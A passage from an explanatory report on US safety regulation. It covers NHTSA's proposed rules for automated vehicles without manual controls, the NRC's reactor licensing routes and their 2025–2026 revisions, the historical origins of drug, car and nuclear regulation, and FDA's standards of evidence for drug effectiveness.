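| Stopping-distance limit | Unchanged | The same |

The braking command would have to come from a system on board, because NHTSA does not want a vehicle that only an outside system can stop. NHTSA originally set a comment deadline of July 27 and later extended it by 30 days.

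In March, NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026) similarly proposed dropping the gear-position display requirement for vehicles without manual controls. Carter's *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes* (2026) reports that the agency also announced new lighting specifications for automated vehicles on October 23. Tesla has an obvious interest in these changes because it has begun producing its Cybercab without human controls. By late July, it had not explained how it would clear the vehicle under federal rules.

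According to *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*, NHTSA expects that companies may no longer need individual exemptions once it completes these amendments. A vehicle like Zoox's would then move from case-by-case approval to self-certification. The change makes sense for the brakes, since the car must still stop within the same distance. But NHTSA would also lose its chance to attach conditions to the driving software. It would keep its general order on crash reporting and its power to recall unsafe vehicles, both of which apply after the vehicles are on the road.

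NHTSA plans to write standards for how automated vehicles drive. Morrison told Bloomberg in July that the agency would first seek comments on "behavioral competencies", the things an automated vehicle must be able to do, and on tests to measure them. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) links the plan to a series of failures, including Waymo cars that drove through construction zones at speed and repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. Morrison hopes to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, and the U.S. Department of Transportation also promised them in the national strategy it released on September 3. If NHTSA finishes the equipment changes first, companies will be able to certify cars without pedals before any federal standard governs how those cars drive.

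Writing the tests will be difficult. Morrison wants a manufacturer to know "with certainty" whether its vehicle meets the requirements, which favors a fixed test that anyone can repeat. But if a dummy pedestrian always steps out at the same place and time, a company could program the car to stop there without making it better at detecting pedestrians. NHTSA warned of this in 2016 and argued that it needed to vary its tests. It believed the law already allowed it to do so, but suggested that Congress amend the requirement for "objective" standards to remove any doubt.

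## How does a reactor get permission to be built and run?

A company that wants to build a power reactor needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whereas a carmaker certifies its own cars. The company can choose among three licensing routes, each named after a part of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), issued Part 50 in 1956. The NRC added Part 52 in 1989 and Part 53 in March 2026 (NRC, 2026).

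### Part 50: a permit to build, then a license to run

Under Part 50, the company first files a preliminary safety analysis report. The report describes the site and the planned reactor, gives the main design criteria, analyzes possible accidents and lists the safety questions that still need research. The AEC hoped the report would spare its staff long exchanges with applicants, and most of the rule on its contents has not changed since 1968, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026).

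NRC staff check the analysis, question the company and write their own safety evaluation. They also review the plant's environmental effects. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent panel of experts, then examines the safety case and advises the commissioners. Its charter (NRC, 2024) gives it this role for both construction permits and operating licenses.

The Atomic Energy Act requires a hearing before the NRC grants a construction permit, even if nobody objects. Until May 2026, NRC rules also required the official presiding over that hearing to weigh the project's environmental costs and benefits and to judge the staff's environmental review. The NRC (2026) removed those requirements, reasoning that the law requires a hearing but no particular findings. The NRC can now hold the hearing earlier, so that it doesn't delay the license. Opponents who raise a specific, admissible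 objection can still get a separate contested hearing.

The NRC can grant the construction permit while the design is incomplete. It must find that the company has described the main features, has a research program for the open safety questions and can reasonably expect to answer them before construction ends. It must also have reasonable assurance that the plant can run at that site without undue risk to the public.

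The applicant later applies for an operating license by submitting a final safety analysis report, which covers the completed design, the operating limits and the plans for running the plant. The staff and the advisory committee review the project again, while inspectors check the construction work. This time the NRC holds a hearing only if someone with a valid objection asks for one. If the NRC is satisfied, it issues the license.

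### The Supreme Court lets construction come first

In 1956 the AEC gave the Power Reactor Development Company a construction permit for Fermi 1, an experimental fast breeder reactor on Lake Erie about 30 miles from Detroit. The advisory committee had warned that there was not yet enough information to show that the reactor could run safely at that site, but the AEC kept the committee's report confidential. In 1957 Congress established the committee in law and required it to report publicly on reactor applications.

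Several labor unions challenged the permit, arguing that the AEC had to settle the reactor's safety before construction, and a federal appeals court agreed. In *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electricians* (1961), the Supreme Court reversed that decision, seven to two. Justice William Brennan, writing for the majority, accepted that the AEC needed some assurance of safety before it issued the permit, but held that it could leave the definitive finding for the operating license. The company built at its own risk, since the AEC could still refuse the license however much the company had spent.

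Justice William O. Douglas, in dissent, doubted that the AEC would feel so free. He wrote that once a company had invested millions, the "momentum is on the side of the applicant". The majority had a practical argument, since nobody could answer every question about a new kind of reactor before building one, but the problem Douglas identified has persisted with the two-step route.

### Why the order was costly

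The problem also affects the builder. Suppose a company expects a plant to earn $6 billion after running costs and to cost $5 billion to build. After it has spent $4 billion, the NRC requires extra safety equipment that costs $1.5 billion. The company needs only $2.5 billion more to finish, so it goes ahead, but the total is now $6.5 billion and the project loses money. If the company had known about the requirement at the start, it would not have built the plant.

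If the company borrowed the $6.5 billion at 8 percent, each year the finished plant stands idle adds $520 million in interest to the loss.

The owners of the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire finished its first reactor in 1986 but did not get a full-power license until March 1990, two years after the lead owner had filed for bankruptcy. The NRC had issued the plant's construction permits in 1976. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the agency began requiring emergency plans for the area within about 10 miles of a plant. For Seabrook, that area included part of Massachusetts, and the state refused to take part in the planning.

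The NRC may have been right to ask for the plans, because the accident had exposed a real weakness. Any regime must decide what to do when a weakness is discovered halfway through construction. But having two full reviews also meant a company had to worry that the second would reopen questions it thought the first had settled.

### Part 52 moves the decisions forward

In 1989 the NRC introduced a way to settle most questions before construction. With an early site permit, a company can resolve most safety and environmental issues about a location before it chooses a reactor. A reactor vendor can get a design certification for a standard design, which others can then use at many sites. A combined license covers building and running the plant. A company can apply for one without either of the earlier approvals, but the NRC must then review the site and the design as part of that application.

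The conditions for operation include a long list of inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria, known as ITAAC. Each entry specifies a feature of the approved design, a way to check it and a result that counts as a pass. For example, an entry might require a valve to close when it loses power, with a test in which workers cut the power and a maximum closing time.

The company performs the checks and reports the results, and NRC inspectors examine a selection of the work. At least 180 days before fuel is due to be loaded, the NRC announces that people can request a hearing. An opponent must show that the plant has failed or will fail a particular criterion, so a general argument that the design is unsafe comes too late.

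By then the NRC is mostly checking whether the company built the design it approved. Measurements can answer that more easily than they can answer whether a design is safe enough, so the last decision is more predictable. But the company must commit to many details before its builders discover which of them are awkward to build.

### Vogtle 3 and 4

Southern Nuclear used all three approvals to add two reactors to the Vogtle plant in Georgia. It chose the AP1000, a standard Westinghouse design.

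| Step | Vogtle 3 | Vogtle 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Company applies for an early site permit | August 2006 | August 2006 |
| Company applies for combined licenses | March 2008 | March 2008 |
| NRC issues the site permit | August 2009 | August 2009 |
| NRC certifies the revised AP1000 design | December 2011 | December 2011 |
| NRC issues the combined licenses | February 2012 | February 2012 |
| Builders pour the first concrete for the reactor's foundation | March 2013 | November 2013 |
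| NRC finds that the plant meets the acceptance criteria | August 2022 | July 2023 |
| Commercial operation begins | July 2023 | April 2024 |

The project didn't follow the order set out in Part 52. The NRC had certified an earlier version of the AP1000 in 2006, but Westinghouse then revised the design, so the agency reviewed the new version and the license application at the same time.

The commissioners approved the licenses four to one, less than a year after the Fukushima accident. Gregory Jaczko, then the chairman, dissented because the licenses did not require the company to make all the safety changes prompted by Fukushima before the reactors ran. Under Part 50, the NRC could have revisited those changes when it considered an operating license. A combined license gives the builder more certainty partly by removing that second licensing decision, although the NRC can still order changes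 for safety.

Part 52 reduced the risk of a late refusal, but it left builders less freedom to depart from the approved design. In 2012 inspectors found that the reinforcing steel for the foundation of Vogtle Unit 3 didn't match that design, and the company needed license amendments before it could pour the concrete. It had to request many more changes during construction. Power Magazine reports that the NRC now says some of the changes it reviewed at Vogtle "may not have been important to safety".

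American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* (2026) reports that the NRC has approved eight of 20 applications under the 1989 framework, and that only two reactors, the Vogtle units, have reached commercial operation. The research group takes this as evidence of an inefficient process, but it also reports that the owners of the other approved projects suspended or ended them because of cost or other factors.

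### Part 53 and the Kemmerer permit

Part 53 mainly changes what a company must show. The company can still seek permission in two steps or apply for a combined license. The older rules were developed around reactors cooled by ordinary water, so developers of other designs had to request exemptions from requirements that made no sense for their plants. Part 53 sets broader safety objectives that any type of reactor can meet, and the developer proposes how to meet them.

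The older rules require a plant to keep performing its safety functions if any single component fails. Under Part 53, a developer can rely more on risk analysis, which estimates how often different combinations of failures would occur and how much harm they would do. This may suit a small reactor that cools itself without pumps. It also makes the safety assessment depend more on estimates, and a new type of reactor has little operating history to check them against.

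Jeremy Bowen, an NRC official, expects the agency to approve designs under Part 53 in 18 months or less and thinks the cost of an application could fall by half or more, Nuclear News reported in *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). Industry's main complaint about earlier drafts was that they were too rigid to use. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, says the final version addresses many of industry's objections. As of mid-November 2026, however, the NRC had received no applications under Part 53, according to Gayed's *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (2026).

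The first commercial construction permit for an advanced reactor in decades came through Part 50 instead. TerraPower applied in March 2024 to build a sodium-cooled reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming. The advisory committee had the application on its agenda in November 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *ACRS Gears Up for Nuclear Plant Safety Review Sessions* (2025), and the NRC (2026) listed the permit among its achievements in May 2026. TerraPower still needs an operating license.

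The old route appeals to developers of a first-of-its-kind reactor because they can start building before they finish the design. It also revives the argument over Fermi 1. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, objected in December 2025 that the NRC had left open whether the plant could safely do without a conventional containment building. He argued that if the agency later decides it cannot, adding one to a plant already under construction would be impractical.

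### Executive Order 14300

President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 on May 23, 2025. It gave the NRC nine months to propose a "wholesale revision" of its regulations and 18 months to finish it, according to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. The NRC missed the second deadline, November 23, 2026. Nieh had said in September that the work would continue "well into next year", Murphy reported in *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027* (2026).

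The US administration wants to cut approval times for new reactors to 18 months and quadruple the country's nuclear capacity by 2050. In *A 'wholesale revision' of US nuclear rules is on the table*, Martucci (2026) counts several dozen rulemakings since the administration's order and asks whether they will bring more reactors into service.

Vogtle's schedule suggests that faster licensing would speed up similar projects only modestly. The NRC took about 46 months to decide on the combined licenses. An 18-month review would have saved the company 28 months, or about 15 percent of the 184 months between its license application and Unit 3's commercial operation. Simpler approval of design changes might have saved more. Faster licensing would matter more for a small reactor that a factory could build in two or three years, because the review would take up a much larger share of the schedule.

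### The July 2026 licensing proposal

On July 1 the NRC proposed a 553-page rule that would change Parts 50, 52 and 53. It was still a proposal in early December. Nieh had aimed to send the commissioners a final version around the end of the year or early in 2027.

The proposal would let companies start some work sooner, according to the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. The NRC would narrow its definition of "construction" to work that could affect a safety-significant function, so a company could build other parts of the plant without waiting for a permit. It would also issue a general license to begin building certain components once it had accepted an application for review, subject to safety, security and environmental conditions.

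A turbine hall poses little danger of a radiation release, so there is a good case for letting work on it begin early. But the company would be spending money before the NRC had ruled on the reactor. Under existing rules, limited early work is already done "entirely at the risk of the applicant", and the Supreme Court took a similar view of Fermi 1. The applicant therefore bears the loss if the NRC refuses, but the agency would still be under pressure to approve a reactor on which money had already been spent.

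Other changes would make approvals longer-lasting and more flexible. Early site permits would no longer expire, but a company would have to update safety and environmental information after 20 years to keep relying on it. Part 50 applicants could submit less detail at the construction stage, as long as the NRC could still make the required findings. Companies could depart from a certified design in certain ways without an exemption. The proposal would also let operators make more changes to running plants without prior approval.

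The executive order also called for strict limits on when the NRC may demand design changes during construction. Under the agency's fairly modest response, it would no longer order changes to a certified design merely to increase standardization, but it could still order them for safety.

Nieh argues that the regulations contain "unnecessary conservatism" and that licensing by exemption is inefficient and unpredictable. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards broadly agrees. In its letter of July 24, *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), the committee supported matching the requirements to each reactor's risk.

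However, the committee warned that making so many changes so quickly could introduce contradictions, and that removing detailed requirements might create new safety vulnerabilities. For example, draft guidance treats compliance with Part 50 or Part 52 as proof that a plant has enough independent layers of protection. The committee accepted this for large water-cooled reactors, whose operating history shaped those rules, but saw no evident reason to assume the same for a reactor with a new coolant and different safety systems.

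### Evidence from government test reactors

The NRC did finish a narrower rule in October. It lets a company support a commercial application with analyses and test data from a reactor that the Department of Energy or the Department of War authorized as a demonstration. The agency received 136 comments on the idea, and the rule was due to take effect in late November, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026).

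Supporters want to avoid paying for the same safety review twice. The executive order went further and said the NRC should look only at risks the other department had not addressed. The NRC's final rule still requires applicants to show how the earlier authorization meets NRC requirements and to explain any differences in design, site, hazards or safety assumptions.

Those differences could be large. A demonstration that runs for a few months at a remote government site can show that the shutdown system works, but it provides little evidence about decades of wear or the risks of operating near a town.

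The NRC also finished a rule on contested hearings that month. It sets up three tracks and is meant to resolve most cases in about a year and the simplest in about six months, according to Newsroom America.

### A smaller role for the advisory committee

On November 17 the NRC published a direct final rule that would cut the advisory committee's work back to the minimum the law requires. The committee would concentrate on safety-significant issues, especially "truly novel or noteworthy" ones. It would no longer automatically review license renewals, and it would need the commissioners' approval before starting a general study of its own.

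The committee would still review the construction permits and operating licenses that the Atomic Energy Act assigns to it. Nieh says the change directs the committee's expertise to "where it matters most", and its chairman, Greg Halnon, also supports the change, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

Gayed, who writes an investment newsletter, welcomes the rule mainly because 85 expected renewals would avoid a second review. The NRC estimates that this would save 87.5 hours per renewal, or about 7,400 hours in all. It expects to save another 73,100 hours by ending the committee's reviews of the agency's safety research, which take place every three years. Most of the saving would therefore come from ending work that does not delay any particular plant.

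The rule will take effect on February 1, 2027, unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments by December 17. In that case, the agency can fall back on an ordinary proposed rule that it published on the same day as this one. Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) criticizes this procedure as a shortcut that gives the change less scrutiny than usual.

The committee's July letter is an example of what such reviews can catch. The committee found that draft guidance on choosing sites explained how to allow for overheating after a loss of cooling, but was unclear about a sudden surge in the chain reaction that the shutdown system failed to stop. It noted that such a surge could do much more damage in some microreactors. The committee could still raise the point when reviewing a novel design under the new rule, but it would need the commissioners' agreement to study the problem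 across all microreactors.

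## Why did each crisis produce a different regime?

Congress required licenses for commercial reactors in 1954, before the country had a commercial nuclear plant or a serious accident at one. Drug approval and federal car safety standards, by contrast, followed public scandals. Reactor licensing is therefore an exception to the familiar pattern of a crisis followed by a new regime.

Scholars often trace new regulatory laws to crises, tragedies or scandals, as Carpenter and Sin note in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007). On this account, a dramatic event angers the public, and elected officials respond with new rules. That explanation accounts fairly well for when Congress acted on drugs and cars, but not for why it chose one kind of control over another.

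### Drugs: a poisonous syrup and a near miss

Before 1938 a company could sell a new drug without testing it or getting the government's approval. In 1933 officials at the FDA, then part of the Department of Agriculture, began drafting a stronger law. David Cavers, one of the outside lawyers who helped them, describes the work in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. He believed that a licensing system would protect consumers better, but that Congress would not have passed one, and he doubted that anyone could yet solve the scientific problems of running it. The drafters kept the FDA's existing role, which was mainly to catch violations after sale, and even this milder bill spent years in Congress.

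In 1937 S. E. Massengill, a Tennessee company, wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections that patients had taken safely as tablets and powder. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavor, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity, and sent out 633 shipments of "Elixir Sulfanilamide" (Ballentine, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, 1981). The elixir killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*.

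FDA sent nearly all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to track down the bottles. With help from local officials, they recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons that Massengill had made. Those six gallons killed 105 people. FDA could seize the drug only because it was called an elixir, which means it should have contained alcohol, and it had none. If Massengill had called it a solution, Ballentine writes, the agency would have had no legal power to ensure its recovery.

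A few animal tests would have revealed the poison, so a requirement to test drugs before sale was an obvious response. None of the earlier bills included such a requirement, and Cavers thought the deaths might well have happened even if Congress had passed those bills. Senator Royal Copeland, the main bill's sponsor, now proposed to bar a new drug unless its maker had a government finding that the drug was "not unsafe for use".

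The Act that President Roosevelt signed on June 25, 1938, contained a weaker rule. A company had to submit its safety tests, ingredients, manufacturing methods and proposed label, but it could sell the drug after 60 days unless the government refused the application. Officials who needed longer could extend the wait to 180 days. Clinical trials can begin today under a similar rule, without approval if the government does not object. The disaster had prompted two proposals with opposite defaults, so it cannot by itself explain which one Congress enacted.

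In September 1960 the drug company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer in charge, found the safety evidence inadequate and kept asking for more, which stopped the application from taking effect. In late 1961 doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application the following March. Thalidomide harmed thousands of babies in other countries but relatively few in the United States.

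Congress then strengthened a law that had just worked. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly its prices, and already had a bill before the Senate. The amendments of October 1962 ended automatic clearance, so a company now needed the FDA's explicit approval. They also required companies to show, with substantial evidence from well-controlled studies, that a drug was effective.

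Thalidomide worked as a sedative, but it endangered the fetus. The effectiveness requirement therefore came more from Kefauver's campaign than from the disaster. The new controls on human trials were more closely connected to the disaster, since Richardson-Merrell had given thalidomide to more than 1,000 American doctors to try on their patients while its application was pending.

### Cars: a book and a private detective

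Deaths on American roads rose from about 36,000 in 1961 to about 47,000 in 1965. People were driving more, but deaths per mile rose too. In November 1965 Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused carmakers of neglecting designs that would prevent crashes or protect people when crashes happened. The first chapter attacked the Chevrolet Corvair, made by General Motors.

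General Motors hired private detectives to investigate Nader's personal life. In March 1966 its president, James Roche, apologized to Nader at a televised Senate hearing. In September President Lyndon Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which required the government to set safety standards and manufacturers to certify that their vehicles met them.

The scandal made it politically difficult to side with the carmakers against any federal law, but it did not favor self-certification over approval. If anything, a company that had hired detectives to follow a critic might have seemed a poor choice to certify its own products. Carpenter and Sin are cautious even about the book's role, saying only that it "purportedly led" to the new rules.

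### Reactors: a license without an accident

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the federal government a near monopoly on nuclear technology. Congress opened the field to private companies in 1954, mainly to keep the country's lead over the Soviet Union and to show that atomic energy had peaceful uses, according to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010). Thomas Murray, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, had warned in 1953 of a "nuclear power race".

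Hiroshima and the Cold War were crises of a kind, but they first led to the 1946 law, which imposed secrecy and government control. The 1954 law loosened that control. *Controlling the Atom*, Mazuzan and Walker's history of early nuclear regulation, finds that lawmakers repeatedly invoked public health and safety but barely discussed what the dangers were. The committee reports on the bill expressed confidence that private companies could take part without creating new hazards. Congress left specific safety standards to the AEC.

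In 1974 Congress divided the AEC, after critics complained that one agency should not both promote nuclear power and regulate it. The NRC took over regulating civilian nuclear activities.

The country's best-known reactor accident came five years later, on March 28, 1979. Small equipment failures and operators' mistakes at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania caused about half of one reactor's core to melt. The plant did not release large amounts of dangerous radiation. Walker's *Three Mile Island*, a history of the accident, calls it the most important single event in the first 50 years of American nuclear power regulation.

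The Three Mile Island accident mainly changed how companies ran their plants. The NRC paid more attention to operator training, emergency planning, each plant's operating history and the small failures that could lead to a severe accident. It also expanded its use of resident inspectors, and the industry set up its own peer reviews. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* likewise describes strict new safety standards aimed at operating practices. New emergency-planning rules delayed some plants, such as Seabrook, but the NRC kept the two-step license and offered no alternative for another ten years.

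### What lawmakers could borrow

If the crises did not determine the form of regulation, it may have depended on factors such as existing laws and bills, the number and value of the products to approve, whether a decisive test existed, the government's own stake in the technology and the industry's bargaining power. Existing laws and the availability of tests explain the most, though neither accounts for all three regimes.

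Borrowing is easiest to see in the nuclear case. Mazuzan and Walker report that George Norris, the lawyer for the congressional committee on atomic energy, took the licensing provisions almost word for word from the Communications Act of 1934. Under that law, the owner of a radio station needed a permit to build the transmitter and then a license to broadcast. The two steps that the Supreme Court later examined in the Fermi 1 case had a precedent in radio, where the usual danger was interference with another station.

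Lawmakers also borrowed for cars, directing officials in the 1966 Act to base the first safety standards on existing ones. The Act required these first standards by January 31, 1967, less than five months after Johnson signed it. The government already had safety requirements for the cars it bought, and the industry had engineering standards. Officials could turn these into federal rules by the deadline, but setting up an office to review every new model would have taken longer.

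Borrowing explains the 1962 drug law better than the 1938 one. The 1962 law took its effectiveness requirement from Kefauver's bill, but Copeland and other lawmakers had to write the 1938 law's new-drug section after the sulfanilamide deaths. They had another model available in a 1902 law that required makers of vaccines, serums and similar products to get a federal license and submit to inspection. Congress had passed that law after a diphtheria treatment contaminated with tetanus killed 13 children in St. Louis in 1901.

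The St. Louis deaths and the sulfanilamide disaster both involved untested medicine that poisoned children, but the 1902 law controlled the factory, while the 1938 law controlled each new drug. The difference makes some sense, because manufacturers made the diphtheria treatment from horses' blood, and one infected horse could ruin a batch of a good product. Massengill's product was dangerous every time the company followed the recipe, so a clean factory would not have helped. Lawmakers had had a licensing model for more than 30 years when Cavers and the other drafters set to work, but it addressed a different kind of failure.

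### How many things there were to approve

A regulator can examine a few expensive reactors one at a time, but not millions of cars. According to Walker and Wellock, only five companies or groups of companies had announced plans for nuclear plants by August 1955. American factories made about 9 million cars and trucks that year, so inspecting each vehicle would have been far more costly.

However, the count depends on the regulated unit, meaning what the law says one permission covers. The FDA approves a drug once, and the company may then make billions of identical pills. A car regulator could likewise approve a model and let the company build hundreds of thousands of copies. European governments do this through type approval, and the EPA does much the same for emissions. A regulator can therefore approve every model even when there are too many vehicles to approve each one.

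The value of each unit matters more for reactors, because a plant costs so much that its builder can afford a long review more easily than the maker of a cheap product can. The site also affects the danger, so two identical reactors may need different emergency plans if one is near a city. Certifying the design can settle many questions for both reactors, but not which emergency plan each one needs.

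### Whether a test could settle the question

A government can let companies certify their own products if it can say in advance what the products must do. For braking distance, for example, the carmaker and NHTSA can run the same test and compare the result with the same limit. In the 1950s, nobody could write a similar test for reactor safety. Walker and Wellock explain that the AEC had to judge applications case by case because it did not know enough to set universal engineering standards and wanted companies to try different designs. The U.S. Supreme Court made a similar point in 1961 when it called reactors "fast-developing and fast-changing".

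New drugs are somewhere in between. Researchers can measure whether patients improve, but a result for one molecule does not settle whether another is safe and effective.

In 1976 Congress wrote this reasoning into the law on medical devices. The law followed injuries to thousands of women from the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, but it set up three classes of device rather than requiring approval for every one.

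| Class | Which devices it covers | Main control in the 1976 law |
|---|---|---|
| I | Those for which general rules are enough | Rules on matters such as labeling and manufacturing |
| II | Those that need more control, where officials know enough to write a performance standard | Performance standards |
| III | Those that support life or could pose serious risks, where officials do not know enough to write an adequate standard | Premarket approval |

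One injury scandal thus led to a law with controls ranging from general rules for tongue depressors to premarket approval for new heart valves. In practice, FDA wrote few of the performance standards the law called for, and in 1990 Congress let it use other controls instead. But the device classes suggest that the choice between standards and approval depended largely on what officials could specify beforehand.

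The main difficulty with this explanation is that regulation can lead to the tests it depends on. Carpenter and Ezell point out that FDA's review standards developed together with advances in pharmacology and experimental methods. Animal tests could have shown in 1937 that Massengill's product was poisonous, but drug companies had little reason to run large controlled trials of effectiveness until the law required them. If lawmakers had waited for every company to have a settled method, they might have waited much longer.

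Europe is another difficulty for this explanation, because its authorities also use repeatable tests for brakes, lamps and seat belts but approve each car model before sale. A good test makes self-certification workable, but a government may still want to see the results before cars are sold.

### Whether the government owned or promoted the technology

Government ownership helps explain why reactor companies needed permission. The 1954 law allowed them to own reactors, but the government kept ownership of the nuclear fuel and control of much of the technical information. A utility therefore could not run a reactor without the AEC's cooperation, unlike a carmaker, which could buy steel and start production.

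The AEC also wanted the reactors to succeed. In 1955, Commissioner Willard Libby worried that "unnecessary regulation" would end the technology before it got started. The Atomic Energy Act required the AEC to impose only the "minimum amount" of regulation needed for security and public safety when it licensed research and development reactors. These aims favored a construction permit that left some safety questions open.

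Promotion may also have weakened the AEC's response to bad news. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on an electrically heated model of a reactor core. They let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. Walker and Wellock report that about 90 percent of the emergency water flowed out through the same break without reaching the core. The model core was only 9 inches long, against 144 inches in a power reactor, and differed from a real one in other ways, so the result did not prove that the emergency systems would fail. But the AEC tried to keep the result from the public and from the congressional committee that oversaw the agency. It had earlier moved money from safety research on existing reactors to a new type it was promoting.

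This history explains why Congress wanted a separate regulator in 1974. It explains staged licensing less well, because the NRC kept the construction permit and operating license after the AEC's promotional work had moved elsewhere. By then the companies and the regulator had worked under those rules for two decades, so they may have kept out of habit a system that promotion had helped create. The history also explains almost nothing about why drugs and cars ended up under different regimes, since the government had no comparable ownership of either.

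### How much the industry could resist

In the 1930s nearly every congressional district had drug and food businesses. Cavers notes that one drug trade group had about 40,000 members, some 37,000 of them retail druggists. Newspapers also had a reason to oppose the bill, since it threatened their advertising revenue. Opponents won important concessions. Congress left drug advertising to the Federal Trade Commission, which had been less aggressive than FDA. Apple growers, who feared strict limits on pesticide residues, secured wider court review of the new law's regulations.

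After the sulfanilamide deaths, however, the Senate passed Copeland's new-drug measure without debate. The industry had been able to delay broad reform for years, but it could not easily defend selling untested poison. The crisis probably mattered most here, by reducing opposition to a specific control that had seemed politically impossible in 1933.

Carmakers had influence too. They first urged Congress to rely on voluntary action and cooperation with the states, then accepted federal standards as support for them grew. Senators rejected a proposal for criminal penalties. Self-certification suited the companies because it let them keep control of their model schedules, but that does not prove they obtained it by lobbying. It also suited the government, which had to issue its first standards in a few months.

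Nuclear companies had a different source of bargaining power, because they could decline to build. Mazuzan and Walker report that Alfred Iddles, president of the equipment maker Babcock & Wilcox, warned Congress in 1954 that parts of the bill, including its licensing provisions, would discourage private investment. Congress still required licenses. Francis McCune of General Electric told lawmakers that heavy regulation was inevitable and need not prevent growth if the rules were clear. A government license could help companies entering a new and dangerous business as well as burden them.

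Having few firms to watch did not lead Congress to require premarket approval for cars. A handful of companies made nearly all American cars in 1966, yet Congress let them self-certify, while the much more scattered drug industry had to submit applications. Approval may still work better where there are only a few firms, as Carpenter and Ezell suggest, because a regulator can identify them and see what they are testing.

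The same carmakers later had to get EPA certificates for their emissions. Their influence cannot explain both outcomes unless it was much weaker on pollution than on safety. The rules more likely differ because an owner may notice bad brakes and can sue after a crash, but nobody can trace an illness to one car's exhaust.

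## How safe does the law say is safe enough?

In its main laws on drugs, cars and reactors, Congress used phrases such as "adequate protection" and "unreasonable risk" rather than setting a maximum risk of death, and left regulators and courts to work out what those phrases required. The FDA may approve a drug that kills some patients if it helps enough others. The NRC, by contrast, may not use the cost of a safer reactor as a reason to accept less than adequate protection.

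### Drugs: benefits against risks

Under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a company must show that its drug is safe through "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable" and provide "substantial evidence" that it works. FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guide for companies, explains that the law defines substantial evidence as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that would let qualified experts fairly conclude that the drug has the effect its label claims. Researchers therefore need a suitable comparison group and safeguards such as random assignment, so that they don't mistake a placebo effect or natural recovery for the drug's effect.

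A very large trial can detect an effect too small to matter to patients, so FDA also judges whether the effect is clinically meaningful. Even a small effect on survival can qualify.

There is no similar threshold for safety. Every drug has adverse effects, and FDA treats a drug as safe if its benefits outweigh its risks when people use it as the label directs. A sleeping pill that caused fatal liver failure in one user in 1,000 would almost certainly fail this test. A cancer drug with the same risk could pass easily if it added years to most patients' lives. FDA may require a larger and more certain benefit when the risk is greater.

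### One pivotal trial or two

Companies commonly test effectiveness at a one-sided significance level of 2.5 percent. This means that a drug with no effect has a 1 in 40 chance of producing a result good enough to pass. If the company must succeed in two independent trials, the chance is

0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625, or 1 in 1,600.

The share of approved drugs that are useless also depends on how many of the drugs companies test are useless, so neither figure gives that share. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, and each trial has a 90 percent chance of detecting a drug that works.

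| | One trial | Two trials |
|---|---|---|
| **If 300 of the 1,000 drugs work** | | |
| Useful drugs that pass | 270 | 243 |
| Useless drugs that pass | 17.5 | 0.4 |
| Useless share of those that pass | 6% | 0.2% |
| **If 50 of the 1,000 drugs work** | | |
| Useful drugs that pass | 45 | 40.5 |
| Useless drugs that pass | 24 | 0.6 |
| Useless share of those that pass | 35% | 1.4% |

When 300 of the drugs work, a second trial prevents about 17 false approvals and causes 27 more false rejections. When only 50 work, it prevents about 23 false approvals and causes fewer than 5 more false rejections, so the case for a second trial is much stronger.

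A single trial can match the two trials' 1 in 1,600 error rate if it meets a stricter threshold. With the same overall chance of detecting a useful drug, it would need about 20 percent fewer patients than the two trials combined. But a flaw in its design would affect all the evidence. FDA notes that two trials with different designs are less likely to share a hidden flaw than two identical ones.

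Vertex tested suzetrigine after two different operations, which provides some of this protection but complicates the arithmetic. Suppose a painkiller works very well after one operation and not at all after the other. It will almost certainly pass the first trial and has a 1 in 40 chance of passing the second. The risk of wrongly concluding that it works after both operations can therefore rise from 1 in 1,600 to 1 in 40, as *Should the two‐trial paradigm still be the gold standard in drug assessment?* shows.

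The calculation also assumes that the company runs only two trials. If it ran five trials of a useless drug, the chance that at least two succeed would be about 1 in 170. FDA therefore considers all the relevant trials, and a sound trial that finds no effect can cast doubt on the successful ones.

### FDA's 2026 position

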